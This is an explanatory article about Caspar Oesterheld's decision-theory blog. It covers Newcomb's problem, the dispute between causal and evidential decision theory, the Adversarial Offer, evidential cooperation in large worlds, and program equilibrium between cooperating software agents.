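# The Universe from an Intentional Stance: Caspar Oesterheld's blog on decision theory

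## The blog and its case for evidential decision theory, 2017 to 2021

*The Universe from an Intentional Stance* is the blog of Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist who works on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. In 2017 he was a researcher at the Foundational Research Institute, which later became the Center on Long-Term Risk. His colleague there, Johannes Treutlein, wrote several guest posts, and the blog also hosts papers by other people, including a 2010 defence of evidential decision theory by Paul Almond. Oesterheld later took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, where he was assistant director of the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab. He now works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to his profile at MATS, a research mentoring programme, his work at Redwood is on how AI models reason about questions whose answers nobody can check.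 He has also posted on the forum LessWrong since 2014, and his page there lists some posts that only link to the blog and others that stand alone.

### Newcomb's problem and the rival theories

Much of the blog grows out of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A very accurate predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that you would one-box, or left it empty if she predicted that you would two-box.

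| | She foresaw one-boxing | She foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Your choice cannot change what is in the opaque box. Let q be your probability that the million is there. One-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so a CDT agent takes both boxes.

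Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that gives the highest expected value conditional on your choosing it. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sums this up as choosing "the most auspicious action". Suppose the predictor is right with probability p, whichever way you choose. If you one-box, you can expect p × $1,000,000. If you two-box, you can expect $1,000 plus a (1 − p) chance of the million. One-boxing wins when

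p × 1,000,000 > (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000,

which simplifies to p > 0.5005. A predictor barely better than a coin is enough. At 99% accuracy the figures are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both.

Oesterheld's May 2017 LessWrong post *Are causal decision theorists trying to outsmart conditional probabilities?* describes the general structure of such Newcomb-like problems. One act has a higher payoff in every state of the world. The other act is evidence that you are in the better state, but does not cause it. When the evidence is strong enough and the difference in payoffs between the states is large enough, CDT recommends the first act and EDT recommends the second.

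The prisoner's dilemma against a copy raises the same problem without a predictor. You and your psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each of you must cooperate or defect. Each does best by defecting while the other cooperates, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A CDT agent defects because her choice has no effect on the twin's, while an EDT agent cooperates because her cooperating is strong evidence that the twin cooperates too. Oesterheld later extended this reasoning to civilisations too far away ever to contact, an idea now known as evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). He also asked whether agents that learn from past reward come to act as EDT prescribes.

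Two newer theories agree with EDT about the twin, but for different reasons. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) sets out functional decision theory (FDT), the rule of choosing the output of your decision algorithm that would have the best results if the algorithm produced it everywhere it runs. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), you follow the policy, a plan from possible observations to acts, that looks best before you observe anything.

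### Impossible outcomes, and what people choose

Each side finds its answer to Newcomb's problem obvious. *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2009) quotes Nozick's remark that people divide almost evenly and that many of them think the other half silly. Oesterheld started from this disagreement in *Decision Theory and the Irrelevance of Impossible Outcomes* (January 2017), asking how anyone can settle the debate if scholars already disagree about the basics. The principle in his title is that outcomes that cannot happen should not affect a choice.

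With a perfect predictor, the principle rules out two cells of the table, because nobody can two-box and find the million or one-box and find nothing. The argument for two-boxing compares the payoffs within each column, $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and then $1,000 with $0, and each comparison uses one of the impossible cells. The remaining cells give $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. Another LessWrong writer rules out the same two cells in *“Fake Options” in Newcomb’s Problem* and calls it an epistemic failure to keep considering them.

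A causalist may doubt that those cells are irrelevant, because judging a choice means asking what would have happened otherwise, which by definition never happens. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reasons this way in *A dutch book against CDT?*. He would take both boxes and get $1,000, and since the opaque box was empty, taking it alone would have got him nothing. For Schwarz, the cell with $0 in it is what justifies his choice. The principle also doesn't apply directly to a predictor who is right 99% of the time, since every cell is then possible. Extending it requires a further premise, that the right choice stays the same when accuracy drops from 100% to 99.9%. That is plausible, but a two-boxer can accept it and argue in the other direction, from two-boxing at 99.9% to two-boxing at 100%.

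A reader in the LessWrong thread on the post raised a different difficulty, that what counts as impossible depends on what you know. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin. On tails she asks you for money, and on heads she pays you a large reward if she predicts that you would have paid on tails. The reward is possible before the toss but impossible once you have seen tails. The reader suggested restricting the principle to outcomes that are impossible at the time of the decision. The restricted principle gives no reason to pay on tails, so it supports EDT's reasoning and not UDT's.

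In June 2017 Oesterheld and Treutlein gathered the polls they could find on Newcomb's problem. Professional philosophers favoured two-boxing by a substantial but not overwhelming majority, and specialists in decision theory favoured it more strongly. Other groups were more evenly split, with a tilt towards one-boxing, and the largest samples were the most even. Two annual surveys of LessWrong readers produced very large majorities for one-boxing. Many people have no settled view. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* reports that 142 of the 217 philosophy undergraduates in the PhilPapers survey (65.4%) gave some answer other than one box or two, and the rest divided about evenly. Some lay two-boxers may hope to fool the predictor, but specialists know that the problem rules this out, so their majority is modest evidence against the blog's side.

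The same month, in *A comprehensive list of decision theories*, Oesterheld tried to catalogue and roughly classify every theory proposed for Newcomb-like problems, including obscure and unpublished ones. The list is a useful reminder that there are more theories than CDT and EDT, so an argument against CDT is not by itself an argument for EDT.

### The Adversarial Offer

One-boxers often point out that they end up rich. Causalists usually reply, as Schwarz does in *On Functional Decision Theory*, that two-boxing is rational even though most two-boxers leave with $1,000, because each of them got $1,000 more than one-boxing would have brought. Since a CDT agent never loses money in Newcomb's problem, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for a case in which the agent voluntarily loses money. Their paper, *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, appeared in *The Philosophical Quarterly*,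 with a LessWrong post announcing it. Vincent Conitzer was Oesterheld's doctoral supervisor.

In their Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each. The buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. If she predicted he would buy B1, only B2 contains money, and if she predicted he would buy neither, both do. Buyer and seller agree that her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

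Whichever box he buys has a 0.25 chance of containing money. He pays $1 for an expected $0.75, so he loses $0.25 on average. An EDT agent foresees this loss and does not buy a box.

A CDT agent values the boxes using the probabilities she holds before taking her own choice into account: p₁ for the prediction that she buys B1, p₂ for the prediction that she buys B2, and p₀ for the prediction that she buys neither. B1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and B2 with probability p₀ + p₁. Since p₀, p₁ and p₂ add up to 1, the sum of these two probabilities is 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. That box looks worth at least $1.50 to her, which is at least $0.50 above the asking price, so she buys it, even though once she has paid she agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

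Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the average loss into a certain one. On Monday the seller, who has already made the prediction, offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. At that point a CDT agent treats her Tuesday choice like any other event. She expects to buy a box and lose $0.25, so she pays the $0.20, although refusing both offers would have cost her nothing.

CDT's defenders might deny that anyone could predict them so well, but the scheme needs very little accuracy. If the seller guesses the purchased box with probability ½ + ε, she can still profit by putting in a prize of slightly more than $2. People are predictable enough for that. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite a rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. A computer program would be even easier to predict if the seller had read its source code.

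CDT never requires the buyer to choose the box by tossing a coin, though this looks like a better escape because an unpredictable buyer would find money half the time and come out ahead. At best, CDT allows the toss as a tie-breaker between boxes that look equally good. If the seller can see the toss and empties both boxes in response, a CDT agent will not want to toss the coin.

Other causalists blame hasty deliberation. As you lean towards B1, you learn that B1 is probably empty, which makes B2 look better, and then the same thing happens with B2. Armendt, in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, argues that this instability is not a problem for CDT if the theory includes a model of deliberation, in which the agent keeps updating her beliefs on her own leanings until they settle at a resting point. In the Adversarial Offer, they settle at even odds between the boxes. Each box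 then looks worth $1.50, more than its price, so she still buys. Schwarz's preferred version, on which an agent should reach the best available resting point, does keep CDT from losing money in a related case by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, because that case has a good resting point. The Adversarial Offer doesn't have one. Walking away is not a resting point, since an agent who is confident of walking away should expect money in both boxes.

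Risk aversion seems to do better. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, considers a close relative of the Adversarial Offer. The agent can take a sure $40 or one of two boxes, with $100 divided between them according to a hostile prediction. Solomon shows that a causalist who gives extra weight to bad outcomes can take the $40. His example weighting squares the probability of doing better. In the Adversarial Offer, a buyer who uses this weighting and thinks a box has a 0.5 chance of being full values the purchase at −$1 + 0.25 × $3 = −$0.25, and declines. But once he is confident that he will decline, he should put the chance that a given box is full at about 0.875 (assuming the seller's errors fall evenly on the two boxes). The same formula then gives the purchase a value of about +$1.30, so declining is not a stable plan for him. In any case, Oesterheld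 and Conitzer stipulate a risk-neutral buyer.

Oesterheld and Conitzer themselves describe the strongest repair to CDT. The buyer could consider several sets of probabilities instead of one, and judge each act by the set that gives it the lowest expected value. Since B1 is probably empty on one set and B2 is probably empty on another, he buys neither. The same rule still leads to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. The Adversarial Offer is thus a strong case against orthodox CDT with precise probabilities, but anyone willing to give up precise probabilities can still defend two-boxing. It also does not favour EDT over its one-boxing rivals, since FDT agents decline to buy a box too.

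### XOR blackmail and the simulated reader

EDT has embarrassing cases too, the oldest of which is the smoking lesion. In this case, a hidden condition causes both a tendency to smoke and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking would be evidence of the condition, so EDT seems to forbid it for no good reason. Evidentialists reply with the tickle defence, which says that the condition works through an urge you can already feel, and that given the urge, the act of smoking tells you nothing more. Oesterheld accepts a version of this defence from Ahmed. In his May 2017 post, he also suspected that causalists may not believe the correlations they grant for the sake of argument. For example, someone in a doctor's waiting room might not be willing to bet that she is more likely to be ill given that she came.

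The tickle defence has a limit, which evidentialists need. If introspection revealed everything the predictor had seen, one-boxing would be no further evidence of a million either, and EDT agents would two-box. So the defence is of little use to them against cases with an accurate predictor.

XOR blackmail is such a case. Levinstein and Soares describe a homeowner who has heard a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. He sends the letter only if either the house is clean and she will pay, or the house has termites and she will not. She receives the letter, which explains all this.

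If she pays, the house has no termites and she loses $1,000, but if she refuses, it has termites and she loses $1,000,000. An EDT agent therefore pays. A CDT agent refuses, because paying has no effect on whether the house has termites. Levinstein and Soares consider the case a decisive objection to EDT, and they call the EDT agent's mistake "managing the news", a phrase they take from the philosopher David Lewis.

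Suppose one such house in a hundred has termites. A homeowner who always refuses to pay expects to lose $10,000 to termites. One who always pays expects the same damage, since paying only changes when the letter comes. She gets it whenever her house is clean, so she loses another $990 on average.

In the LessWrong thread on *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail problem*, a reader replied that blackmail is a kind of attack, and that any theory does badly against people who set out to attack its followers. An evidentialist who says this must also give up the Adversarial Offer as an argument against CDT, since its seller designs her scheme around the buyer's theory too, and in both cases the victim could refuse. Oesterheld and Conitzer instead distinguish the cases by what the agent learns. They count XOR blackmail among the cases where an EDT agent's plans shift over time. Before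 any letter arrives, she would pay to bind herself to refuse, but afterwards she pays the blackmailer. She still loses $1,000, but she has learned something in between, whereas nothing happens between the CDT agent's Monday and Tuesday.

Treutlein tried to show that an EDT agent need not pay. His guest post of May 2017, *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, starts with how the predictor makes his prediction. If he simulates the homeowner reading the letter, the simulated reader must be unable to tell that she is simulated, or the simulation would be useless to him. So whoever is reading the letter should wonder whether she is the simulation. She then reasons as though she had not yet learned anything about termites from the letter, and her reasoning becomes, in Treutlein's phrase, "more updateless".

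Whether this works depends on how she reasons about which reader she is. Suppose that the predictor runs one simulation whether or not there are termites, and that a simulated reader cares about the real homeowner's money. Every possible world then contains at least one reader. Under one rule, the self-sampling assumption, she treats herself as a random draw from the readers in whichever world is actual. Reading the letter then gives her no evidence about termites, whatever she decides. The expected cost is $10,990 if she pays and $10,000 if she refuses, so she refuses, as Treutlein hoped.

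The rival rule, the self-indication assumption, makes worlds with more readers proportionally more likely. If she is someone who pays, the clean worlds have two readers (one simulated, one real) and the infested worlds have one, so her paying is again evidence of a clean house. The expected costs become about $6,020 for paying and $19,800 for refusing, so she pays after all. Adopting the self-sampling assumption because she then refuses to pay would mean judging beliefs by the decisions they lead to, a view that *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* calls pragmatism and rejects.

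Treutlein's reply also requires a predictor who simulates the homeowner. If the predictor judges her by her past behaviour instead, she has no reason to doubt that she is real. The reply therefore covers only some versions of XOR blackmail, and EDT still pays in the others. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, which discusses a version where both boxes are see-through, likewise explores how the predictor's choice of simulation scheme can change the reasoning of EDT and CDT agents.

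Where it succeeds, it also helps CDT. The LessWrong reader who wanted to date the impossible outcomes pointed out that a CDT agent who might be the predictor's simulation behaves roughly like an EDT or UDT agent in Newcomb's problem. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real chooser, and cares about what the real chooser receives. If she is simulated, one-boxing causes the million to be in the box, and if she is real, it costs her $1,000. One-boxing is therefore worth $499,500 more in expectation, so she takes one box on purely causal grounds.

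## Cooperation with distant civilisations, 2017 to 2025

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, you face one opponent who thinks exactly as you do. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) considered very many agents who think a little like you but are too far away to contact. He concluded that if such agents exist, you should give weight to their values, because your doing so makes it more likely that they give weight to yours. Oesterheld published the paper in August and summarised it on the blog in September. He called the idea multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR), the earlier name for ECL.

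### From a donation game to a large universe

Superrationality is Douglas Hofstadter's idea that similar reasoners should cooperate because they will probably choose alike. In the version of Hofstadter's game that Oesterheld uses, 20 people each receive a letter and answer C or D without talking to one another. Answering C gives each of the other 19 players $2, and answering D gives the player herself $5. D leaves her $5 better off whatever the others do, but each player gets $38 if everyone answers C and only $5 if everyone answers D.

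According to the letter, all 20 players think in similar ways about such problems. If your answering C raises the probability that each of the others answers C by d, you can expect 19 × d × $2 more from them, which is more than $5 once d is above about 0.13.

Among people on Earth, d is seldom that high, because you usually know a lot about the people you deal with. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker with an excellent record of prediction who reads your card and tells you that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. After that, you can learn almost nothing more about their answers from your own. You have no such information about civilisations too distant for any telescope to observe, so he applies superrationality to them and expects it to matter little between people.

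The argument for cooperating with distant civilisations has four premises. The universe must be large enough to hold many agents who think about these problems much as you do, in parallel worlds or very far away. Your values must extend to what happens there. Lukas Gloor defends this premise in *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, an introduction for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), by arguing that suffering is bad wherever it happens. Some of these agents must have different values from yours, or there would be nothing to trade. Finally, the right decision theory must take into account correlations between your decisions and theirs, as EDT, FDT and UDT all do.

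Suppose that helping other value systems costs your own values c, that each of N distant civilisations could benefit your values by b, and that your cooperating raises the probability that each of them cooperates by d. Cooperation pays when

N × d × b > c.

Oesterheld assumes that 99.99% of agents do not correlate with you, and that a billion others are each one percentage point more likely to cooperate if you do. If you cooperate, you should then expect ten million more cooperators. If each of them produces only 0.001 units of what you value, you should be willing to give up anything less than 10,000 units here.

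This can look like Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous prize outweighs everything else. Oesterheld replies that many small, nearly independent chances add up to an almost certain gain.

Some distant agents might instead tend to do the opposite of what you do. There is a limit to how common this can be, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always agree. Among n agents, the average covariance between two agents' choices can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(n − 1)), which is close to zero in a large group.

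### Helping those who cannot repay you

The agents you help can be different from the ones who help you. In Oesterheld's donation ladder, a long line of people each choose between giving the next person $5 and keeping $2. Nobody knows their place in the line. The person you help can't help you, but the person before you faces the same choice and reasons as you do. If you give, that person probably gives too, and you get $5 instead of $2.

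The arrangement breaks down if everyone learns her place in the line. The first person has nobody before her, so she keeps the $2. The second can foresee this and keeps hers as well, and the same reasoning applies to everyone after her. Players who choose a policy before learning their places, as UDT prescribes, would still give.

A powerful civilisation has a reason to treat a weak neighbour well, since it may itself be the weak neighbour of another. Oesterheld would exclude from cooperation only agents who don't cooperate superrationally at all. An agent who adopts any narrower rule because it suits them should expect others to adopt rules that exclude them. Pretending to help is also pointless, because nobody is watching and one agent's half-hearted help is evidence that others will help half-heartedly too.

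### A deal that nobody can discuss

Oesterheld argues that to get the full gains from trade, all cooperators should act on the same compromise utility function, a weighted sum of their individual ones. He relies on a theorem, going back to the economist John Harsanyi, that the compromise must be a weighted sum if it ranks one prospect at least as high as another whenever every cooperator does.

The theorem does not specify the weights. Two agents who each favour their own values will pass up chances to benefit the other slightly more than themselves. Rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and adding them up can divide the gains unequally, since a millionaire who made that deal with a beggar would spend half her fortune on his wishes and get little back. Oesterheld prefers weights that give every cooperator the same expected gain from joining, though he did not settle how to measure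 that gain.

The weights also depend on when the cooperators choose them. Oesterheld imagines two agents who will each control a cake machine. One likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, the other the reverse, and neither yet knows which flavour the machines make. Each will be able to send herself one cake or send the other agent 1.2 cakes. If they maximise the plain sum of their utilities, the agent who prefers the flavour gets 2.2 cakes, worth 4.4 units of utility to her, and the other gets none. At even odds on the flavour, each expects 2.2 units from this plan, compared with 1.5 if both keep their own cake. Then they learn that the flavour is vanilla. The strawberry lover now gets nothing under the plan, but would have had one cake without it. Oesterheld argues that both should commit before they learn the flavour.

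*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein 2023, first written in 2018) treats the choice of weights as a bargaining problem. Treutlein shows that cooperators must all maximise the same weighted sum to reach an outcome that nobody can improve on without making someone worse off. He rejects setting the weights by a rule for rescaling utilities, because this may leave some agents worse off than with no deal. He suggests the Nash bargaining solution instead, which maximises the product of the parties' gains relative to no deal. Agents who cannot communicate might each settle on it because they expect the others to.

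It is less clear what each party would get without a deal when there are no negotiations to break down. A subgroup may also do better by leaving the general deal and cooperating among themselves, sometimes at a third party's expense. Evidential reasoning doesn't pick out a single deal either. Treutlein uses an equilibrium concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, in which each player's act is the best one conditional on her choosing it. Every outcome that all players prefer to the ordinary non-cooperative equilibrium can be an equilibrium in this sense, so distant agents would have to pick the same one, or nearly the same one, without communicating.

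### What to do about it

Oesterheld's practical advice is mostly indirect. He recommends promoting ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection. He also recommends making sure that our descendants cooperate superrationally, since they will be better at working out what distant agents want. He thinks the most important step may be making sure that future superintelligent AI systems reason correctly about decision theory.

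As rules of thumb, he also suggests leaving a resource to another prominent value system if it is very valuable to that system but only mildly useful to you, and not campaigning on issues that divide cooperators evenly. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's proposal that charities for and against gun control redirect the part of their spending that would cancel out to a cause both support. Oesterheld applies the same reasoning to moral advocacy, because promoting your own values is evidence that others are promoting theirs, and the efforts may cancel out.

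Helping distant agents directly would require knowing what they want. Oesterheld thinks biological and cultural evolution provide at least weak evidence of this, but humans have only one planet's history to generalise from. Leaving the question to better-informed successors avoids most of the guesswork. Promoting reflection and pluralism still requires guessing that distant cooperators benefit from them on the whole. The advice about AI requires few guesses about alien values, but it depends heavily on the argument being right. If the correlations don't exist, a superrational AI would give resources away and get nothing in return.

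### Betting on evidential decision theory

In the guest post *Three wagers for multiverse-wide superrationality*, Treutlein (2018) outlined three wagers for the view that MSR should affect what people do. A wager is an argument for acting on a hypothesis because a great deal is at stake if it is true, even if it is probably false. These wagers are meant for people who think causal decision theory (CDT) is probably correct and may therefore feel free to ignore MSR.

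*The Evidentialist's Wager*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, presented a wager on EDT itself in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 2021. The paper credits the central argument to MacAskill and adds that Oesterheld, Treutlein and Carl Shulman had each discovered it independently.

"The Evidentialist's Wager" replaces the money in Newcomb's problem with doses of a cure for a fatal disease. One box always contains one dose, the other contains either ten or none, and the predictor is 99% reliable. Under causal decision theory, two-boxing saves one more life than one-boxing. Under evidential decision theory, one-boxing saves 8.8 more lives in expectation, 9.9 compared with 1.1.

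If you give EDT a credence of only 1%, weighting each theory's stakes by your credence in it gives 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives for one-boxing and 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 for two-boxing. EDT's stakes would have to be 11.25 times higher to favour one-boxing. If other agents face similar problems, and your one-boxing makes each of them 1% more likely to one-box, each adds 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives to EDT's stakes, before weighting by credence. They add nothing to CDT's stakes, because you have no causal effect on them. With 1,025 such agents, the two options are equal. MacAskill and colleagues consider this a modest number, since by one estimate Earth alone could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives. The calculation works only for altruists, who care about lives saved by strangers they will never meet.

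The weakest step is weighing the theories against each other, because perhaps you should just follow the one you find most probable. MacAskill and colleagues respond with two examples. If a million lives are at stake according to EDT but only a stick of gum according to CDT, one-boxing seems right, and if the stakes are reversed, two-boxing does. But you can also be uncertain about the rule for acting under uncertainty about decision theories, so you need a further rule, and so on without end. They call this regress a major challenge and argue only that if you should hedge between the theories, you should usually act as EDT recommends.

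A critic might also say that putting both theories on one scale of value unfairly favours EDT. Total utilitarianism similarly outweighs average utilitarianism if the two are scaled to agree about a world with one inhabitant. MacAskill and colleagues reply that their scale can favour CDT too. In their example, you choose between boxes of money for charity. Your evil twin faces the same choice with half the amounts and gives his winnings to a cause that undoes your good. Because his choice is correlated with yours, the stakes for EDT fall to $4,800, while those for CDT remain at $10,000.

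The wager becomes harder to accept in an infinite universe. MacAskill and colleagues compare expected value in ever larger regions around you, and on this method any credence in EDT above zero is enough for the wager to succeed. Many readers will take that as a reason to distrust the weighting. The method also conflicts with the principle that a world is better if someone in it is better off and nobody is worse off, although they note that its rivals have serious problems too.

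Even if the wager succeeds, it shows only which theory to follow. A large universe raises the stakes of whatever EDT recommends. MacAskill and colleagues accept that if most distant agents tended to do the opposite of what you do, EDT would recommend two-boxing, with equally high stakes.

### Whose choices yours is evidence about

The inequality N × d × b > c omits a cost. Some of the distant agents who reason like you also share your values. When you cooperate, they too become more likely to spend their resources on other people's goals, and your shared values lose by it. Let Nₒ be the number of agents with other values and dₒ your correlation with each of them, and let Nₛ and dₛ be the same quantities for agents who share your values. In a large universe your own sacrifice is negligible beside theirs, so cooperation pays when

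Nₒ × dₒ × b > Nₛ × dₛ × c.

A bigger universe multiplies the gains and losses from cooperation equally, so size alone cannot make up for weak correlations with agents whose values differ from yours. Treutlein's model has the same structure. He weights the gains by your probability that another agent has different values, and the losses by your probability that the agent shares yours.

In one of Oesterheld's examples, a woman who cares only about reducing suffering lives in a world with little of it left. She can gain 1 unit for her own values or produce 100 for others. Elsewhere, an art lover in a world already full of interesting art could relieve a great deal of suffering with an equally small sacrifice. If both kinds of agent are equally common and the woman's choice is equally good evidence about both, her values gain 100 times what they lose through cooperation. Cooperation no longer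 benefits her values if her choice is more than 100 times stronger evidence about agents who share them than about agents who don't.

In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (2025), Anthony DiGiovanni considers a large gap of this kind plausible. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents correlate much more with those who share their values, and concludes that ECL probably gives no guidance to humans or early AI systems. The LessWrong post *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* makes the same case and defers to his version.

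Oesterheld had a partial answer in 2017. An agent can apply a decision theory to any goals, so even 20 sadists playing for hours of torture would do best to cooperate with one another. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, two writers who agree that non-causal considerations matter, have very different values. Their example shows that agents can reason alike without wanting the same things, but it doesn't show that dₒ is close to dₛ. Oesterheld raised the possibility that correlations are especially strong among agents with the same values, and left it to further research. He also suspected that there is no simple way to work out how different agents' decisions correlate. DiGiovanni's objection therefore stands, though a large enough difference between b and c could still outweigh it.

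Your own values may also be evidence about how common they are. Treutlein's simplest model has two value systems with equal resources, and the benefit from spending on either grows with the square root of the amount spent. If each side thinks that half of all other agents belong to the opposite side, the best symmetrical deal raises each side's expected value by about 41%. The gain falls to about 5% if each side thinks the share is a quarter, and to 0.6% if it thinks the share is a tenth. It shrinks because you have fewer agents to help you and each of them gives less. The gain falls more slowly if returns are logarithmic, which means that the first resources spent on a neglected goal do even more good. Updating on your own values can therefore make the gains very small, but it removes them completely only if you become certain that everyone shares your values.

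An updateless agent could avoid this by keeping to the deal she would have accepted before she knew her own values. Like the strawberry lover, she would then be honouring a deal that she may now expect to leave her worse off. Treutlein discussed updateless decision theory (UDT) and utility functions in a guest post on the blog.

### From aliens to AI systems

In 2023 Lukas Finnveden wrote a series of posts on what ECL would imply in practice, beginning with *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds*. CLR's *Overview* (2017, since updated) lists eight of them. One is *ECL with AI*, and others are about whether we can benefit the values of distant AIs and whether our choices are analogous to theirs. The second question also concerns dₒ, but for minds that differ more. Oesterheld had suggested that two AI systems built explicitly on the same decision theory might correlate more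 strongly than two humans do. If so, AI systems' reason to cooperate with each other in this way would be stronger than humans' reason to cooperate with them.

Oesterheld discussed evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) on the podcast The Filan Cabinet in August 2025. The argument in the episode notes starts from "at least some small probability of a very large multiverse", whereas in 2017 he had called a vast universe probable. The weaker premise is enough if the gains from cooperation in a large universe are great, which they are only if your choice is good evidence about what agents with other values will choose.

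CLR hosted much of the early work, but its *Overview* now states that ECL "is not currently one of our research priorities". Oesterheld still follows the part of his 2017 advice about AI, and is working with Emery Cooper and Chi Nguyen to influence which decision theory AI systems follow. On the funding platform Manifund, one of their backers called the project very promising but "sign uncertain", meaning that it might do harm even if it succeeds.

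## Cooperation between AI agents, 2018 to 2026

One software agent may be able to check whether another will cooperate by reading or running its code, which you cannot do with a distant civilisation or the twin in the next room. In October 2023 Oesterheld told the podcaster Daniel Filan that he sees the central problem of cooperative AI as one where two companies or governments each build an AI system, and the two systems then meet in a situation where they could either cooperate or come into conflict. From 2018 he worked on this problem mostly in academic papers, many with co-authors.

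### Programs that read each other

The standard model comes from *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004). Each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and then chooses an action. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating gives the other player 3 and defecting gives yourself 1. Both players get 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, she gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Now suppose both players submit the same program, which cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against every other program. Both get 3. If one player submits a different program instead, the other player's program defects against her, so she gets at most 1.

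Unlike the case for cooperating in the twin prisoner's dilemma, this argument doesn't depend on EDT or a related theory. A player who changes her program causes the other program to act differently, so a CDT agent would submit the cooperative program too. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a February 2026 interview with Filan, Oesterheld said he thinks asking which program a person should submit is less philosophical than asking what a program should do when others can predict and simulate it. He considers the connection between the two questions unsettled.

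The exact-copy program is fragile because both programs defect if one player types an extra space. Looser text comparisons are easy to exploit. Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which programs searched each other's code for particular words. He thought the winner contained those words but defected anyway.

### Robust program equilibrium

A more natural approach is to run the other program and copy what it does. But if both players submit such a program, each has to run the other before it can act, and neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoided this with a small change:

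1. With a small probability ε, cooperate without looking at the other program.
2. Otherwise, run the other program against this one, and do whatever it does.

When two of these programs meet, the first usually simulates the second, which usually simulates the first, and so on. The chain has a chance ε of stopping at every step, so the chance that it reaches n simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the average number is (1 − ε)/ε. If ε is 0.05, the average is 19 simulations, and fewer than one run in a hundred reaches 100. The last program in the chain cooperates, and every program before it copies that move, so both players' programs cooperate.

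To see that this is an equilibrium, suppose that you submit the ε program and your opponent submits something else, which cooperates against yours with probability c. Your program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c. Her expected payoff is

3 × [ε + (1 − ε)c] + (1 − c) = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)c.

This rises with c as long as ε is below 2/3. With ε at 0.05, she gets 1.15 if her program always defects and 3 if it always cooperates, so she can't improve on cooperation. Her program also can't be written to cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game, since it receives the same input in both. The reader of the blackmail letter in Treutlein's guest post was in the same position.

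Oesterheld compares the ε program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. He similarly turns other strategies that respond only to the last move into programs for games played once. The programs inherit properties of the strategies, such as how far an opponent can exploit them. Commenters on online forums had already described programs very similar to the ε program, and he acknowledges one of them in his paper.

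The program is robust in that it responds to what the other program does, regardless of how that program is written. Oesterheld pointed out in the 2026 interview that nobody has formally defined this kind of robustness. A game theorist at a conference had found the lack of a definition strange.

### Proof instead of simulation

Mihaly Barasz and colleagues took an earlier, logic-based approach in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). They studied a program that cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. This looks circular when the program plays against a copy of itself, because it cooperates only if it proves that the same program cooperates.

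Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, removes the difficulty. By this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be the statement that the program cooperates with its copy. A proof of P would make the program cooperate, so P would be true. The system can prove this from the program's code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P. Both copies therefore find the proof and cooperate. Andrew Critch later showed that the argument still works when the programs search only proofs up to a certain length, provided the limit is high enough.

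The practical drawback of relying on proofs is that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network, whereas anyone who has the network can run it. Simulation has its own drawback, since the two programs must run each other for more rounds when ε is smaller. Filan called this wasteful. Oesterheld largely agreed, but suggested that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and skip most of the computation.

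*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) showed that the ε program and several proof-based programs cooperate with one another, so players don't have to agree on one approach. The easiest case is a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". The proof is immediate against the ε program, which either cooperates anyway or copies its opponent's action.

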